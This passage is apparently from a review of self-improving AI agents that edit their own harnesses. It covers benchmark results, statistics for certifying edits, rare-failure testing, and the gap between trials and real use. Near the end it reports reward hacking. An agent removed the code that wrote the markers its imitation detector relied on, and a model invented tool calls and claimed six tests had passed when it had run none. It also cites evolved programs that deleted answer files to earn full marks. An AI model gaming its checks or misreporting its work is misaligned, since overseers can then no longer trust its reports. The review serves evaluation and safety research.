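Later work has changed how agents reproduce in other ways. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task to find which traits explain the difference and are worth passing on. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another successor, in which an agent that reviews the coding agent's work evolves alongside it.

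Zhang and colleagues' design also depends on the agent's job being similar to editing itself. A coding agent that gets better at coding presumably gets better at rewriting its own code, but a correspondence agent that writes better letters may be no better at programming a memory system. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by putting the part of the agent that does tasks and the part that writes new versions into one program and letting the agent rewrite both. An edit could then damage the agent's way of making edits, as happened when Yin and colleagues' agent changed its own improvement module, but *Hyperagents* keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, which would still hold the earlier versions.

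### Self-Harness

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a stronger model diagnosed the agent's failures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Self-Harness* (June 2026) whether a model could improve its own harness without such help. They kept the model fixed, started with a simple harness, and divided each benchmark's tasks into two groups. The agent attempts the first group, and the system sorts its failures by cause. The same model then reads these failure patterns and proposes several small edits to the harness, each aimed at a different weakness. It never sees the second, held-out group.

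The system tests every edit on both groups. If Δ<sub>in</sub> and Δ<sub>out</sub> are the changes in the number of tasks passed in the first group and the held-out group, it accepts an edit only when

Δ<sub>in</sub> ≥ 0, Δ<sub>out</sub> ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

An edit fails if it helps the agent solve ten more tasks in one group but one fewer in the other. If several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them. In the published algorithm, the merged harness immediately replaces the current one, and the system doesn't test the edits together until the next round.

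The researchers ran the loop with three models on three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line; SWE-bench Verified; and AppWorld, which tests tasks that span several applications. The scores rose in both groups in all nine cases:

| Benchmark | Model | First group, before and after | Held-out group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
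| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| | GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% → 58.2% | 34.8% → 40.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1% → 42.5% | 18.2% → 39.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 53.7% → 58.2% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7% → 62.8% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0% → 60.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 47.8% → 92.2% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

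Many of the accepted edits look like they would help with almost any task. Qwen's harness gained a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged. On one task, the Qwen agent had written the required script, failed several times to correct it, and deleted it before finishing. With the new harness, it recreated the script and left it in place. MiniMax's harness gained instructions to create the required output early and to change course after 50 tool messages.

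The rise in every held-out score is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because the acceptance rule uses those scores. It rejects any edit that lowers them and favours edits that happen to raise them. An edit with no real effect would pass roughly one time in four. GLM-5 had one more success in 66 attempts on held-out SWE-bench tasks and 66 more in 180 attempts on AppWorld. Luck cannot explain the AppWorld gain. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accepted edits may still reflect the failures typical of one benchmark, and that riskier changes to a harness would need a stricter test. To estimate the gains fairly, they would have needed a third group of tasks not used to accept edits.

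### Evidence that edits memorise fixes

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark with 89 tasks, into 45 tasks for improving a harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Across three models, the average score on the final test was 63.2 per cent with both the starting harness and the evolved one. One model gained 1.2 points, another lost 1.4 and the third did not change. The researchers concluded that the edits mostly captured shortcuts specific to the search tasks.

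The researchers also asked whether the computing power would have been better used on a simpler method. With a budget of five attempts per task and no access to the tests, the models averaged 72.3 per cent when they tried each task five times with the original harness and picked the answer they judged best. They averaged 68.2 per cent with a single attempt on the original harness and 67.4 per cent with the evolved harness. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent after evolving its harness. When every method could use the tests, five separate attempts reached 82.0 per cent and the evolved harness reached 69.7 per cent.

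The correspondence agent could also keep its old memory system, write five replies to each letter and send the one it judges best. That takes five times as much work on every letter, whereas a better memory system would keep helping after a single trial. Wang and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't rule out that an evolved harness could save work in the long run, but the harness would first have to do better on new tasks, and in their test it didn't.

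The evidence for memorisation is strong for this method on this benchmark, but the search tried only five harnesses per model, starting from one with a single tool, and the final test was too small to detect a modest gain. *HarnessCompass* (2026) compares its own method, which accepts only edits that are not specific to particular tasks, with the one that Wang and colleagues used. On 500 software tasks, the starting harness scored 51.8 per cent, the older method 55.5 and the newer one 61.0. On the 450 tasks outside the search, the newer method scored 60.4 per cent and the older one 54.7, a wider gap than on the 50 tasks inside it. So checking how general an edit is can matter most on tasks that the agent hasn't seen.

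*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which gains from tested changes shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks. To counter this, its method draws every batch of training tasks from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work for several kinds of task at once, and then tests the result on five benchmarks not used in training. *RRSI* (2026) keeps the search from overfitting by filtering out task-specific logic and allowing for noise in the scores when deciding whether to accept an edit.

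By contrast, *Raven* (2026) reports one experiment in which an evolved harness did better on held-out tasks from all seven benchmarks, with the model held fixed. The gain on SWE-bench Verified, measured on only 26 tasks, did not meet the paper's criterion.

Editing the harness seems to help more on some tasks than on others. In a second set of experiments, Yike Wang and colleagues used video games that the agent has to learn by playing. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could revise its whole harness during play and 43.3 when it could only refine its attempts under the same budget. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 and 21.1, respectively. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compares successive images of the game.

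Each of these edited harnesses served a single game, so the result shows fast learning within a task. Nobody tested whether the tools helped with the next game. More recently, the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses features OpenAI designed for managing context. This 37-point difference supports the idea that harnesses are worth improving, whether people or agents do it.

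### Who benefits from an edit

A model's score after an edit depends on how good the model already was, how good the edit is and how well the model can use it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin et al., 2026) separates these factors by varying the model that writes the edits independently of the model that works with them. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), such experiments found that once a model can follow instructions reliably, it writes edits about as useful as a leading model's. They also found that models of middling ability benefit most from the edits. Weak models often fail to use the new tools and rules, and the strongest gain mainly on long, complicated tasks.

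If this is right, a variant's improvement depends on the model as well as the edit. An agent that tests a new memory system with one language model may lose much of the gain if it later switches to a better model, just as the Polyglot harness only helped the Claude models a little.

In Shah and Kathrotia's own experiment, a weak starting harness limited the model Gemini 3.8 Flash to 12 turns to fix a bug and never shortened its record of what it had read. Stronger models then improved the harness in different ways, using 12 tasks to develop changes and 8 others to check them. The final test used 40 new tasks, half from the same software project and half from another. The researchers then ran the finished harnesses, unchanged, with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon.

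| Harness | Solved by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text processed per task (tokens) | Solved by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 of 40 | 114,800 | 4 of 40 |
| Starting harness, best of three attempts | 2 of 40 | 237,600 | not tested |
| Written rules added | 1 of 40 | 60,500 | 6 of 40 |
| Whole harness rewritten without checks | 17 of 40 | 451,600 | 12 of 40 |
| One part changed at a time, with checks | 16 of 40 | 46,700 | 15 of 40 |

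Here the changes clearly carried over to new tasks, partly because the starting harness was so poor. An agent that already works well would have less to gain. Repeated attempts didn't help, because the record of what the agent had read overflowed the model's context in the same way each time.

Shah and Kathrotia say that checked changes outperform wholesale rewrites. The checked harness solved 16 tasks against the rewritten harness's 17 with the first model, and 15 against 12 with the second, which is too close to show that it solves more. But it processed about a tenth as much text with the first model and less than a quarter as much with the second. The checks also rejected an edit that raised the turn limit to 18. The edit had improved the score on the development tasks but lowered it on the checking tasks, so it would have been committed if it had been tested only on the development tasks.

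The written rules did worst with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The first rule told the agent not to finish with an empty or untested fix, yet on the unfamiliar project the share of tasks it finished without testing rose from 15 to 30 per cent. A program that blocked the agent from finishing without testing eliminated the problem. So an agent may well understand a change to its instructions and still not behave differently, which is another reason to observe how a variant behaves.

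### What these systems keep fixed

None of these systems changes the language model. A harness can help a model remember what it has read or check its work, but it can't supply ability that the model lacks. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, had one fixed model rewrite the harness it used to play text-based games. Progress rose by 15.0 to 39.3 percentage points on four sets of moderately difficult games. On two sets of easy puzzles, the evolved harness also handled nearly all of the tasks that the search had never used. On NetHack, a notoriously hard adventure game, evolving the harness brought no improvement. According to Zhou, improvement is limited by the model's own ability and by whether the agent can learn from the score what went wrong.

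The systems also leave the final scoring to an outside benchmark, so an agent can't raise its score by grading its own work more generously. But the agent then improves only in ways that the benchmark rewards. A human has to notice when the benchmark has problems, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

Most systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep the search procedure fixed too. *Hyperagents* lets the agent change how it writes new versions, and Zhou's agent can rewrite its strategy for choosing and keeping versions, though the outermost program that runs these rewrites stays fixed. These systems provide little evidence about an upload editing its own character, because each edit would also change what judges the next one.

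### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The studies disagree about memorised fixes partly because they used different controls. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer to other benchmarks, but didn't compare their best agent with repeated attempts by the starting agent at equal cost. Yike Wang and colleagues made that comparison, but only for a short search on few tasks.

A decisive experiment would run a long search on several benchmarks, freeze the resulting agent, and test it on hundreds of tasks from other benchmarks, written after the models finished training. For comparison, the starting agent would get the same computing power per task and use it for repeated attempts. A second comparison would repeat the search with the starting agent making every edit, to measure what self-improvement adds. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for causal evidence of why an edit helped, which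 researchers could get by removing the final agent's edits one at a time and repeating the test.

Each search would also have to run several times, since one lucky early edit can affect everything after it. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's costs, five full runs and five with a fixed editor would total about $160,000, not counting any final tests.

If the evolved agents beat repeated attempts on the new benchmarks with several models, the changes would be real improvements. If they won only on new tasks from the benchmarks used in the search, the changes would be specialised, which could still suit a correspondence agent that answers the same kinds of letter every year. If they won only on the tasks used in the search, the changes would be memorised fixes. If the self-editing version's lead over the fixed editor grew over the rounds, that would be the first good evidence that these agents get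 better at improving themselves, and not only at their tests.

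## How many trials a reliable decision takes

Most of the $160,000 for the experiment above would go on running agents through tasks. People who favour trial copies expect such costs to shrink, and Karnofsky thinks experiments on copies could be much smaller than today's and still be more informative. Making the copies costs almost nothing, but a decision also needs evidence. How much it needs depends on the size of the difference the agent wants to detect and how often it is willing to be wrong.

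### Confirming a gain

In a paired trial, the incumbent and the variant attempt the same task. The trial counts as 1 if only the variant succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if they do equally well, so the average over many tasks estimates the gain, *g*. Wu and colleagues give a number of paired trials that is enough to confirm a gain when the test may accept a useless variant with probability α and miss a real gain with probability β:

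*n* > (2 / *g*<sup>2</sup>) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))<sup>2</sup>

The formula comes from adding two margins for chance. A useless variant averages more than √(2 ln(1/α) / *n*) with probability at most α, so the test accepts only variants whose average is above that threshold. A variant with a real gain of *g* averages less than *g* − √(2 ln(1/β) / *n*) with probability at most β. If *g* is greater than the sum of the two square roots, the test accepts a useless variant with probability at most α and rejects a variant with gain *g* with probability at most β.

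With a 5 per cent chance of false acceptance and a 10 per cent chance of a miss, about 2,100 paired trials are enough to confirm a gain of 10 percentage points. The allowances for these two errors are then 5.3 and 4.7 points, respectively. Confirming a gain of 2 points, a fifth as large, takes 25 times as many trials, about 53,000. If the agent divides a shared error budget among all its tests, confirming the 10-point gain takes about 3,700 trials at the tenth test and 6,300 at the thousandth.

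These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because the formula allows for the worst case, in which the two versions disagree on every task. Two copies that differ by a single edit will agree on most tasks, so comparing them takes far fewer trials. The last two columns below use standard paired tests with the same error rates.

| Real gain | Trials that always suffice | If the versions disagree on 30% of tasks | If the variant never fails where the incumbent succeeds |
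|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2,100 | 250 | 80 |
| 2 points | 53,000 | 6,400 | 400 |
| 1 point | 211,000 | 25,700 | 800 |

Testing both versions on the same tasks cancels some of the noise, and more of it cancels the more alike the copies are. If each version succeeded about half the time, the agent would need 250 shared tasks to confirm a 10-point gain, compared with about 420 tasks per version if the two attempted separate sets.

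But small gains remain expensive to detect. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cost about $6 per task, so 250 paired trials would cost about $2,900 and 6,400 would cost about $75,000, more than three times as much as the whole search that produced the best agent. If each task takes an agent two weeks, 250 paired trials can run in parallel and finish in two weeks, but they use 19 years of computing. Somebody also has to write 250 two-week tasks and mark 500 results, and copying the agent doesn't reduce that work.

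### The luck of the winner

So far the agent has tested one variant that it chose beforehand. An agent with 100 variants will instead look at the one that scored best, and part of that score is luck. Suppose all 100 are equally good, each succeeds at half of all tasks, and each attempts 200. The standard error of a score, its typical distance from the truth, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035,

or about 3.5 points. The best of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winner looks nearly 9 points better than it is. The best of 10 would look about 5 points better and the best of 1,000 about 11. (The excess is somewhat smaller if all the variants attempt the same 200 tasks, because they then share some of their luck.)

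When the variants really do differ, the winner usually is better than average, but by much less than its score suggests. If true ability varies with a standard deviation of *s* and the standard error is *e*, the real part of the winner's lead is a share *s*<sup>2</sup> / (*s*<sup>2</sup> + *e*<sup>2</sup>) of the apparent lead, assuming bell curves for both. Suppose *s* is 2 points. Testing 100 variants on 200 tasks takes 20,000 attempts, which the agent could also divide in other ways:

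| Variants | Tasks for each | Winner's apparent lead over the average variant | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 10.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 400 | 7.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |

In this example, the agent finds a slightly better variant by trying 20 ideas carefully than by trying 100 quickly, and it gets a much more accurate score. If the variants differed more in ability, the agent would do better to try more of them.

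A retest on fresh tasks, which Wu and colleagues require, removes this inflation because luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over. But a retest on another 200 tasks would still have an error of about 3.5 points, more than the winner's real lead in any row of the table. To confirm a gain of 2.5 points when the versions disagree on 30 per cent of tasks, the agent needs about 4,000 fresh paired trials.

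If the agent uses the same tasks in every round, they soon stop being a fresh test of its edits. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this effect in small language models, with up to 3 billion weights, that edited their own instructions over many rounds. The usual rule kept any edit that raised the score on the same 40 development questions. When the models answered with some randomness and no real improvement was available, this rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 separate questions, 72 to 100 per cent of those edits did not help, and the weakest model ended 4.9 points worse than it started.

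ZayxShawn replaced the rule with a betting test similar to the one in Wu and colleagues' certificates. The test ignores questions where the two versions tie, multiplies the stake by 1.5 when the variant wins and by 0.5 when it loses, and commits the change once the stake has grown twentyfold. A variant that never loses passes after eight wins. In runs where the agent could delete one planted harmful instruction, the test committed only that deletion, and it used about 18 per cent fewer evaluations than the usual rule because it could stop early.

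That may seem like few trials, but the planted instruction was easy to detect because it lowered the models' accuracy by 57 to 74 points. The bet loses money on average unless the variant wins at least 63 per cent of the questions on which the versions differ. If they differ on 30 per cent of questions, the test will usually reject any change that gains less than about 8 points, however many copies the agent runs. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, which lowered accuracy by about 18 points, the test recovered 14 of them on average. The usual rule recovered all 18, but 17 per cent of its commits were harmful.

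### Rare failures

Some changes raise the average score and cause a disaster once in a long while, such as sending one customer's letters to another. To guard against this, the agent runs the variant many times and hopes to see no disaster at all. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

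(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. If one failure turns up along the way, the agent needs about 4.7 million. It is harder still to show that a variant is no worse than an incumbent that already fails once in a million runs. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes roughly 25 million runs of each version.

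In the planted-instruction runs, ZayxShawn's test made five commits with each model, and none was false. By the same rule, the true error rate for each model could still be as high as 45 per cent.

Engineers met this problem long before anyone built self-editing agents. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a control system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that rate, testers would expect to wait 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for one copy to fail, and 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought even the 114-year test was hopeless, because fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

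Copyable software removes that obstacle, since ten million copies could get through 10 billion hours in about six weeks. But at a dollar an hour, those hours would still cost $10 billion. Butler and Finelli also point out that testers have to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes much longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a clean test. A person who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for *T* hours without failing should put the chance of another *t* clean hours at

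*T* / (*T* + *t*).

A thousand hours without a failure justify even odds that the agent will run another thousand without one, but only about one chance in a thousand that it will last another million. Any higher estimate needs good reasons beyond that record.

The incumbent's long record without failures is weaker evidence for the variant than it seems, even though the two programs are nearly the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a correction can introduce a new fault, with no limit on the harm it could do, and that running the corrected program for a long time without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. When the agent commits a change, it therefore gives up some of its earlier evidence of safety.

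Most engineers respond by not relying on software to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants that assumes safety-critical software will fail at least 1 in every 10,000 times it has to act, so other safety mechanisms have to provide any further protection. About 30,000 runs without a failure would support a rate of 1 in 10,000, and an agent that can copy itself could do that many. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of the most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also includes a warning that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. An agent could follow the nuclear example by limiting what any version of itself can do and by keeping its snapshots where no version can delete them.

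### When copies repeat the same trial

The rule of 3 / *n* assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of identical copies in identical conditions are not. If a million copies of a variant start from the same snapshot, read the same letter and use no randomness, they write the same reply, so the million runs count as one trial.

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so running a million copies on one letter could show how often the variant mishandles that letter, but not how often it mishandles letters in general. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 copies on each of 1,000 letters and sees no failures. If the letter alone determines whether the variant fails, the agent has only 1,000 independent trials, which rule out a failure rate above 3 in 1,000. The limit would be 3 in a million if all the runs were independent.

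Mixing up the copies a little may not be enough either. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input makes it more likely that another will fail there too. Forks of one agent have more in common than separately written programs, because they share their code and all their faults as well as the problem they have to solve.

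So the agent should use extra copies to test varied conditions. It learns more from a thousand runs on different customers, dates and kinds of request than from a million runs on one letter. Varied test cases are harder to get than copies, though. If the correspondence agent has received 20 letters a day for two years, it has 14,600 real letters to test on. It can write more itself, but these will tend to lack whatever it would not have thought of.

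### Whether finding or certifying changes holds agents back

If evidence is the expensive part, a self-editing agent may stall even though it keeps having good ideas. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, try to separate this case from the one in which the good ideas have run out. If each change an agent generates is good with probability *P*, independently of the others, a pool of *N* changes contains at least one good one with probability

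1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The agent cannot adopt good changes more often than that under any testing rule. If it adopts them much less often, certification is the bottleneck.

They tried this on an agent that solves data-science programming problems. Using three methods, the agent generated 288 changes to its harness in pools of four, and adopted those that passed a validation test on 48 problems. The researchers also ran every working change three times on each of 56 other problems. A change met their target if its fixes on previously failed problems added at least 5 points to the overall score, while success rates on previously solved problems shifted by no more than 50 points on average. Depending on the method, 26 to 39 per cent of the changes met the target, but only 2 of the 288 passed validation. With the best method, the formula suggests that up to 86 per cent of pools contained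 a change that met the target, but the agent adopted one from only 2 of 24 pools.

This is evidence that certification was the bottleneck, but it probably overstates the number of good changes. The 50-point limit is so loose that a change could meet the target and still lower the overall score. The shares also come from small, noisy tests. When Cai and colleagues reran the three most promising changes, they could confirm only one, with an overall gain of at least 5.6 points. The agent had refused that change because validation used only 48 problems. Its fixes had appeared to add 14.6 points, but the lower confidence limit was 3.8, below the required 5.

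On the NetHack games, by contrast, Zhou's agent gained nothing by rewriting its harness, and more trials would probably only have confirmed this more precisely.

Cai and colleagues also prove that certification gets harder as an agent improves. An agent that is a distance *u* from a perfect score can gain at most *u*. In the worst case, the number of runs that any testing procedure needs grows at least in proportion to 1 / *u*. With the method they analyse, it is enough for the number of tasks and the runs per task to each grow roughly as 1 / *u*<sup>2</sup>, so the total number of runs grows roughly as 1 / *u*<sup>4</sup>. An agent that gets ten times closer to a perfect score may therefore need at least ten times as many runs to certify its next improvement, and up to about ten thousand times as many with that method.

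A badly designed test can stop an agent even earlier. Suppose a rule lets a change lower accuracy by up to 10 points on tasks the agent already solves, and conservatively counts the full 10-point loss against every change. If tasks are scored only as pass or fail, no change to an agent that solves more than 91 per cent of its tasks can pass the test, because even fixing every remaining failure would not make up for the assumed loss. Cai and colleagues show that a rule based on each change's measured losses can certify improvements beyond that point.

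More copies also let an agent explore more radical redesigns, which can remove the guarantee that it will learn well from examples. In standard learning theory, a learner with enough examples will do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in its repertoire, whatever the cases are like, but only if the repertoire has limited *capacity*. One measure of capacity is the largest number of cases for which the repertoire can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything the agent could turn itself into under its own rule for accepting edits.

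A program that separates two kinds of number with a polynomial curve might raise the curve's degree by one whenever that improves its score. By degree 199 it can fit any set of answers to 200 cases, including random ones, so a perfect score on those cases is no evidence that it will get the next one right. One proposed safeguard is for an agent to accept an edit only if the edit improves the score on separate data by a set margin and keeps the capacity to fit arbitrary answers under a cap that depends on how much data the agent has.

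The theorem marks a boundary more than it gives practical advice, and it assumes that the cases come from an unchanging source. Capping the harness at 10,000 bits, about half a page of text, limits its capacity, but the agent would still need around 1.4 million letters before standard theory guaranteed that every possible harness scored within 5 points of its true ability. A fresh retest of one frozen variant avoids this problem, because the variant can't adapt to letters it hasn't seen. The cap matters more for what the agent learns after the commit. A new memory system flexible enough to fit any set of old letters would score well on them but learn little that applied to new ones.

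### When more copies stop being worth their cost

Extra runs of the same letters reduce only one of two kinds of noise. Let *B* be the part of the variation in results that comes from differences between letters, and *W* the part that comes from randomness in how a copy answers. With *m* letters and *r* runs of each version on each letter, the standard error of the measured gain is

√((*B* + *W* / *r*) / *m*).

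The agent can increase *r* by running more copies, but it needs more letters to increase *m*. Suppose *B* is 0.1, *W* is 0.2, and the agent tests on all 14,600 of its letters. With one run per letter, the smallest gain it can reliably confirm is about 1.3 points. Five runs per letter reduce that to 0.9 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 0.8. After about five runs per letter, the agent would do better to wait for new letters.

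Even when more trials would help, the gain may be too small to pay for them. For an agent that answers 7,300 letters a year, a 2-point gain means 146 better replies a year. Confirming it takes 6,400 paired trials at one run per letter, or 12,800 replies, which is nearly two years of the agent's ordinary work. If a bad reply costs the firm as much as computing 100 replies, the trial pays for itself within a year. Confirming a half-point gain would take about 205,000 replies, requiring far more letters than the archive holds, and would take 56 years to pay off. If 1,000 firms used the same agent and could pool their letters, that trial would pay off in three weeks. Cheap copies therefore favour widely used agents, which can spread the cost of a trial over more letters.

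An agent can also run fewer trials by using its regular work as evidence. If a change is easy to undo and its faults would show quickly, the agent can commit after a modest retest and keep recording results as it works. This doesn't suit a change that could damage the agent's judgment, or one whose harm takes months to appear no matter how many copies run at once.

Returns also fall as an agent runs out of large faults to fix. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system, whose developers corrected a fault after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini add that in some large systems, corrections eventually became as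 likely to make the software less reliable as more. An agent at that stage would need trials mainly to keep its own corrections from harming it, and it could run fewer trials by making fewer corrections.

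## How trials differ from real conditions

The calculations in the previous section treat each trial as a fair sample of the work the agent will do later. If so, more trials give the agent a more accurate estimate of how a change will perform. But if the trials leave out something that affects that work, running more of them only measures the wrong quantity more precisely. Critics of testing on copies think this happens with most changes worth worrying about. Supporters think the agent can make its trials realistic enough that the difference doesn't matter.

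A short inequality shows when extra evidence cannot help. Suppose the agent has some rule for accepting or rejecting changes after a trial. Let α be the chance that it rejects a harmless change and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Let *d* be the largest gap between the probability of any set of trial results under a harmless change and under a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − *d*.

The rule accepts a harmless change with probability 1 − α and a harmful one with probability β, and these probabilities can differ by at most *d*. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to agents that judge their own edits. If harmful and harmless changes look exactly alike in the trial, *d* is zero, and a rule that rejects 90 per cent of the harmful changes must also reject 90 per cent of the harmless ones. More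 trials raise *d* only if each trial has some chance of showing the difference.

### Customers and rivals that respond

In most sandboxes, nobody reacts to the change. Suppose the correspondence agent disputes every complaint, and each of the 100 complaints a month takes £15 of staff time. A variant sends a £10 refund at once instead. Tested on old letters, the variant saves £500 a month. After the agent commits it, customers learn that complaining gets them a refund, the number of complaints doubles, and the refunds come to £2,000 a month, which is £500 more than the agent's original approach cost. Testing on more old letters would not reveal this increase, because customers wrote them before the change.

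Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, put this into symbols. In a simplified notation, let V(*a*, *w*) be how well version *a* does in world *w*. A trial in unchanged surroundings measures

V(new, old world) − V(old, old world),

while the agent cares about

V(new, new world) − V(old, old world).

When a modified agent is tested in a world that has not yet responded to the change, the error in its estimated value is V(new, new world) − V(new, old world). This error depends entirely on how the world responds. The surroundings may respond directly, as when nearby cars brake because one changes lane, and other agents may respond more slowly by changing their own strategies.

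One test of this effect used Leduc poker, a simplified form of the game. Of the strategy changes that looked better in the trial, 2.5 per cent turned out worse when the opponent had one step to respond, and 51.7 per cent did when it had eight. Across 90 decisions in two poker games and a simulated hunting game, the best option in the trial differed from the best option in use 51 times. Opponents in these games gain directly by adapting. Customers would have much less reason to respond to an agent's new memory system than to its new refund policy, so the figures are a warning about changes that affect how the agent treats other people.

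Trading partners also respond to how the agent behaves. A variant that bargains harder may get lower prices from simulated suppliers, which lose nothing by agreeing. Real suppliers might agree once and then quote higher prices the following year, or stop dealing with the firm. The agent could have copies of itself play the suppliers and customers, but these copies would share its mistaken ideas about how suppliers and customers behave.

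### Harms that take time

If a change does no harm until day 200, a ten-day trial gives the same results as it would for a harmless change, so *d* is zero however many copies run. Sotala's remedy of testing each copy over an extended period works here only if the trial runs past day 200.

Running the copies faster helps when the harm depends on something inside the software. The correspondence agent has collected 14,600 letters so far, so a memory system that fails once it holds 30,000 notes would take more than another two years to fail in ordinary use. The agent can find the fault in an afternoon by filling the memory with invented letters.

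Other harms depend on people outside, whose replies a fast copy still has to wait for. By the reasoning of Amdahl's law, if waiting takes up a share *w* of the trial and the copy runs *s* times as fast, the trial takes

*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*

of its original time. An agent that spends five minutes on each of 20 letters a day works for 100 minutes and waits for the other 1,340, so *w* is 93 per cent. At a thousand times normal speed, a year's trial with real customers would still take 340 days. Sotala describes the same kind of limit in the "speed explosion", a scenario in which fast digital researchers design ever faster computers. Each generation takes less time than the last until some step, such as physically building the machines, can't go any faster.

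An upload's outside world includes its friends. An edit that makes an upload slightly less interested in other people might do no visible harm for months but end most of its friendships over five years. If the friends are also uploads, they could take part in the trial at high speed, but they would have to be copied too. Biological friends can't be sped up, so a trial that included them would take the full five years.

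An agent that watches each change for a year before trying the next can make only one change a year. It can go faster by committing new changes while still watching the old ones, but if something goes wrong months later, any of the recent changes may be responsible. An agent with many instances could keep a few of them on each older version for a year or more, so that a slow harm shows up as a growing difference between the groups. This only works if the judgment used to compare the groups has not changed too.

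### Scoring well without the quality

Edits that memorise fixes for the test tasks do solve those tasks, but a variant can also raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues found this when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal. When its context grew very long, the agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes stopped using its tools and wrote out an imaginary tool call and result. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

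The researchers wanted the system to stop the model from imitating tool calls. To detect imitation, they had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, it was imitating a tool call. They tested each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks and gave it up to 2 points per task, the first for a log free of imitation and the second for using a tool at every step.

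The system ran for 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67, mainly because its ancestors had learned to detect imaginary tool calls and strip them from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits. Although the instructions forbade it, the second edit removed the code that wrote the markers the detector relied on, so the detector found nothing and the fault remained.

The agent's comment in the code describes the edit as a switch to a structured log format, and perhaps the model that wrote it intended nothing more. The edit received a perfect score either way. An agent that always commits its best-scoring variant would have chosen this one over the variant that legitimately scored 1.67. Testing on 300 tasks instead of 3 would not have exposed the problem, because the edit would have received a perfect score on all of them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from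 the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when they did not.

Researchers who evolve programs have collected many similar cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that was meant to repair a faulty number-sorting program but made it always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another run, a variant deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave full marks to every variant. An agent that runs 100 variants at once therefore has to keep them away from each other's results as well as from the outside world.

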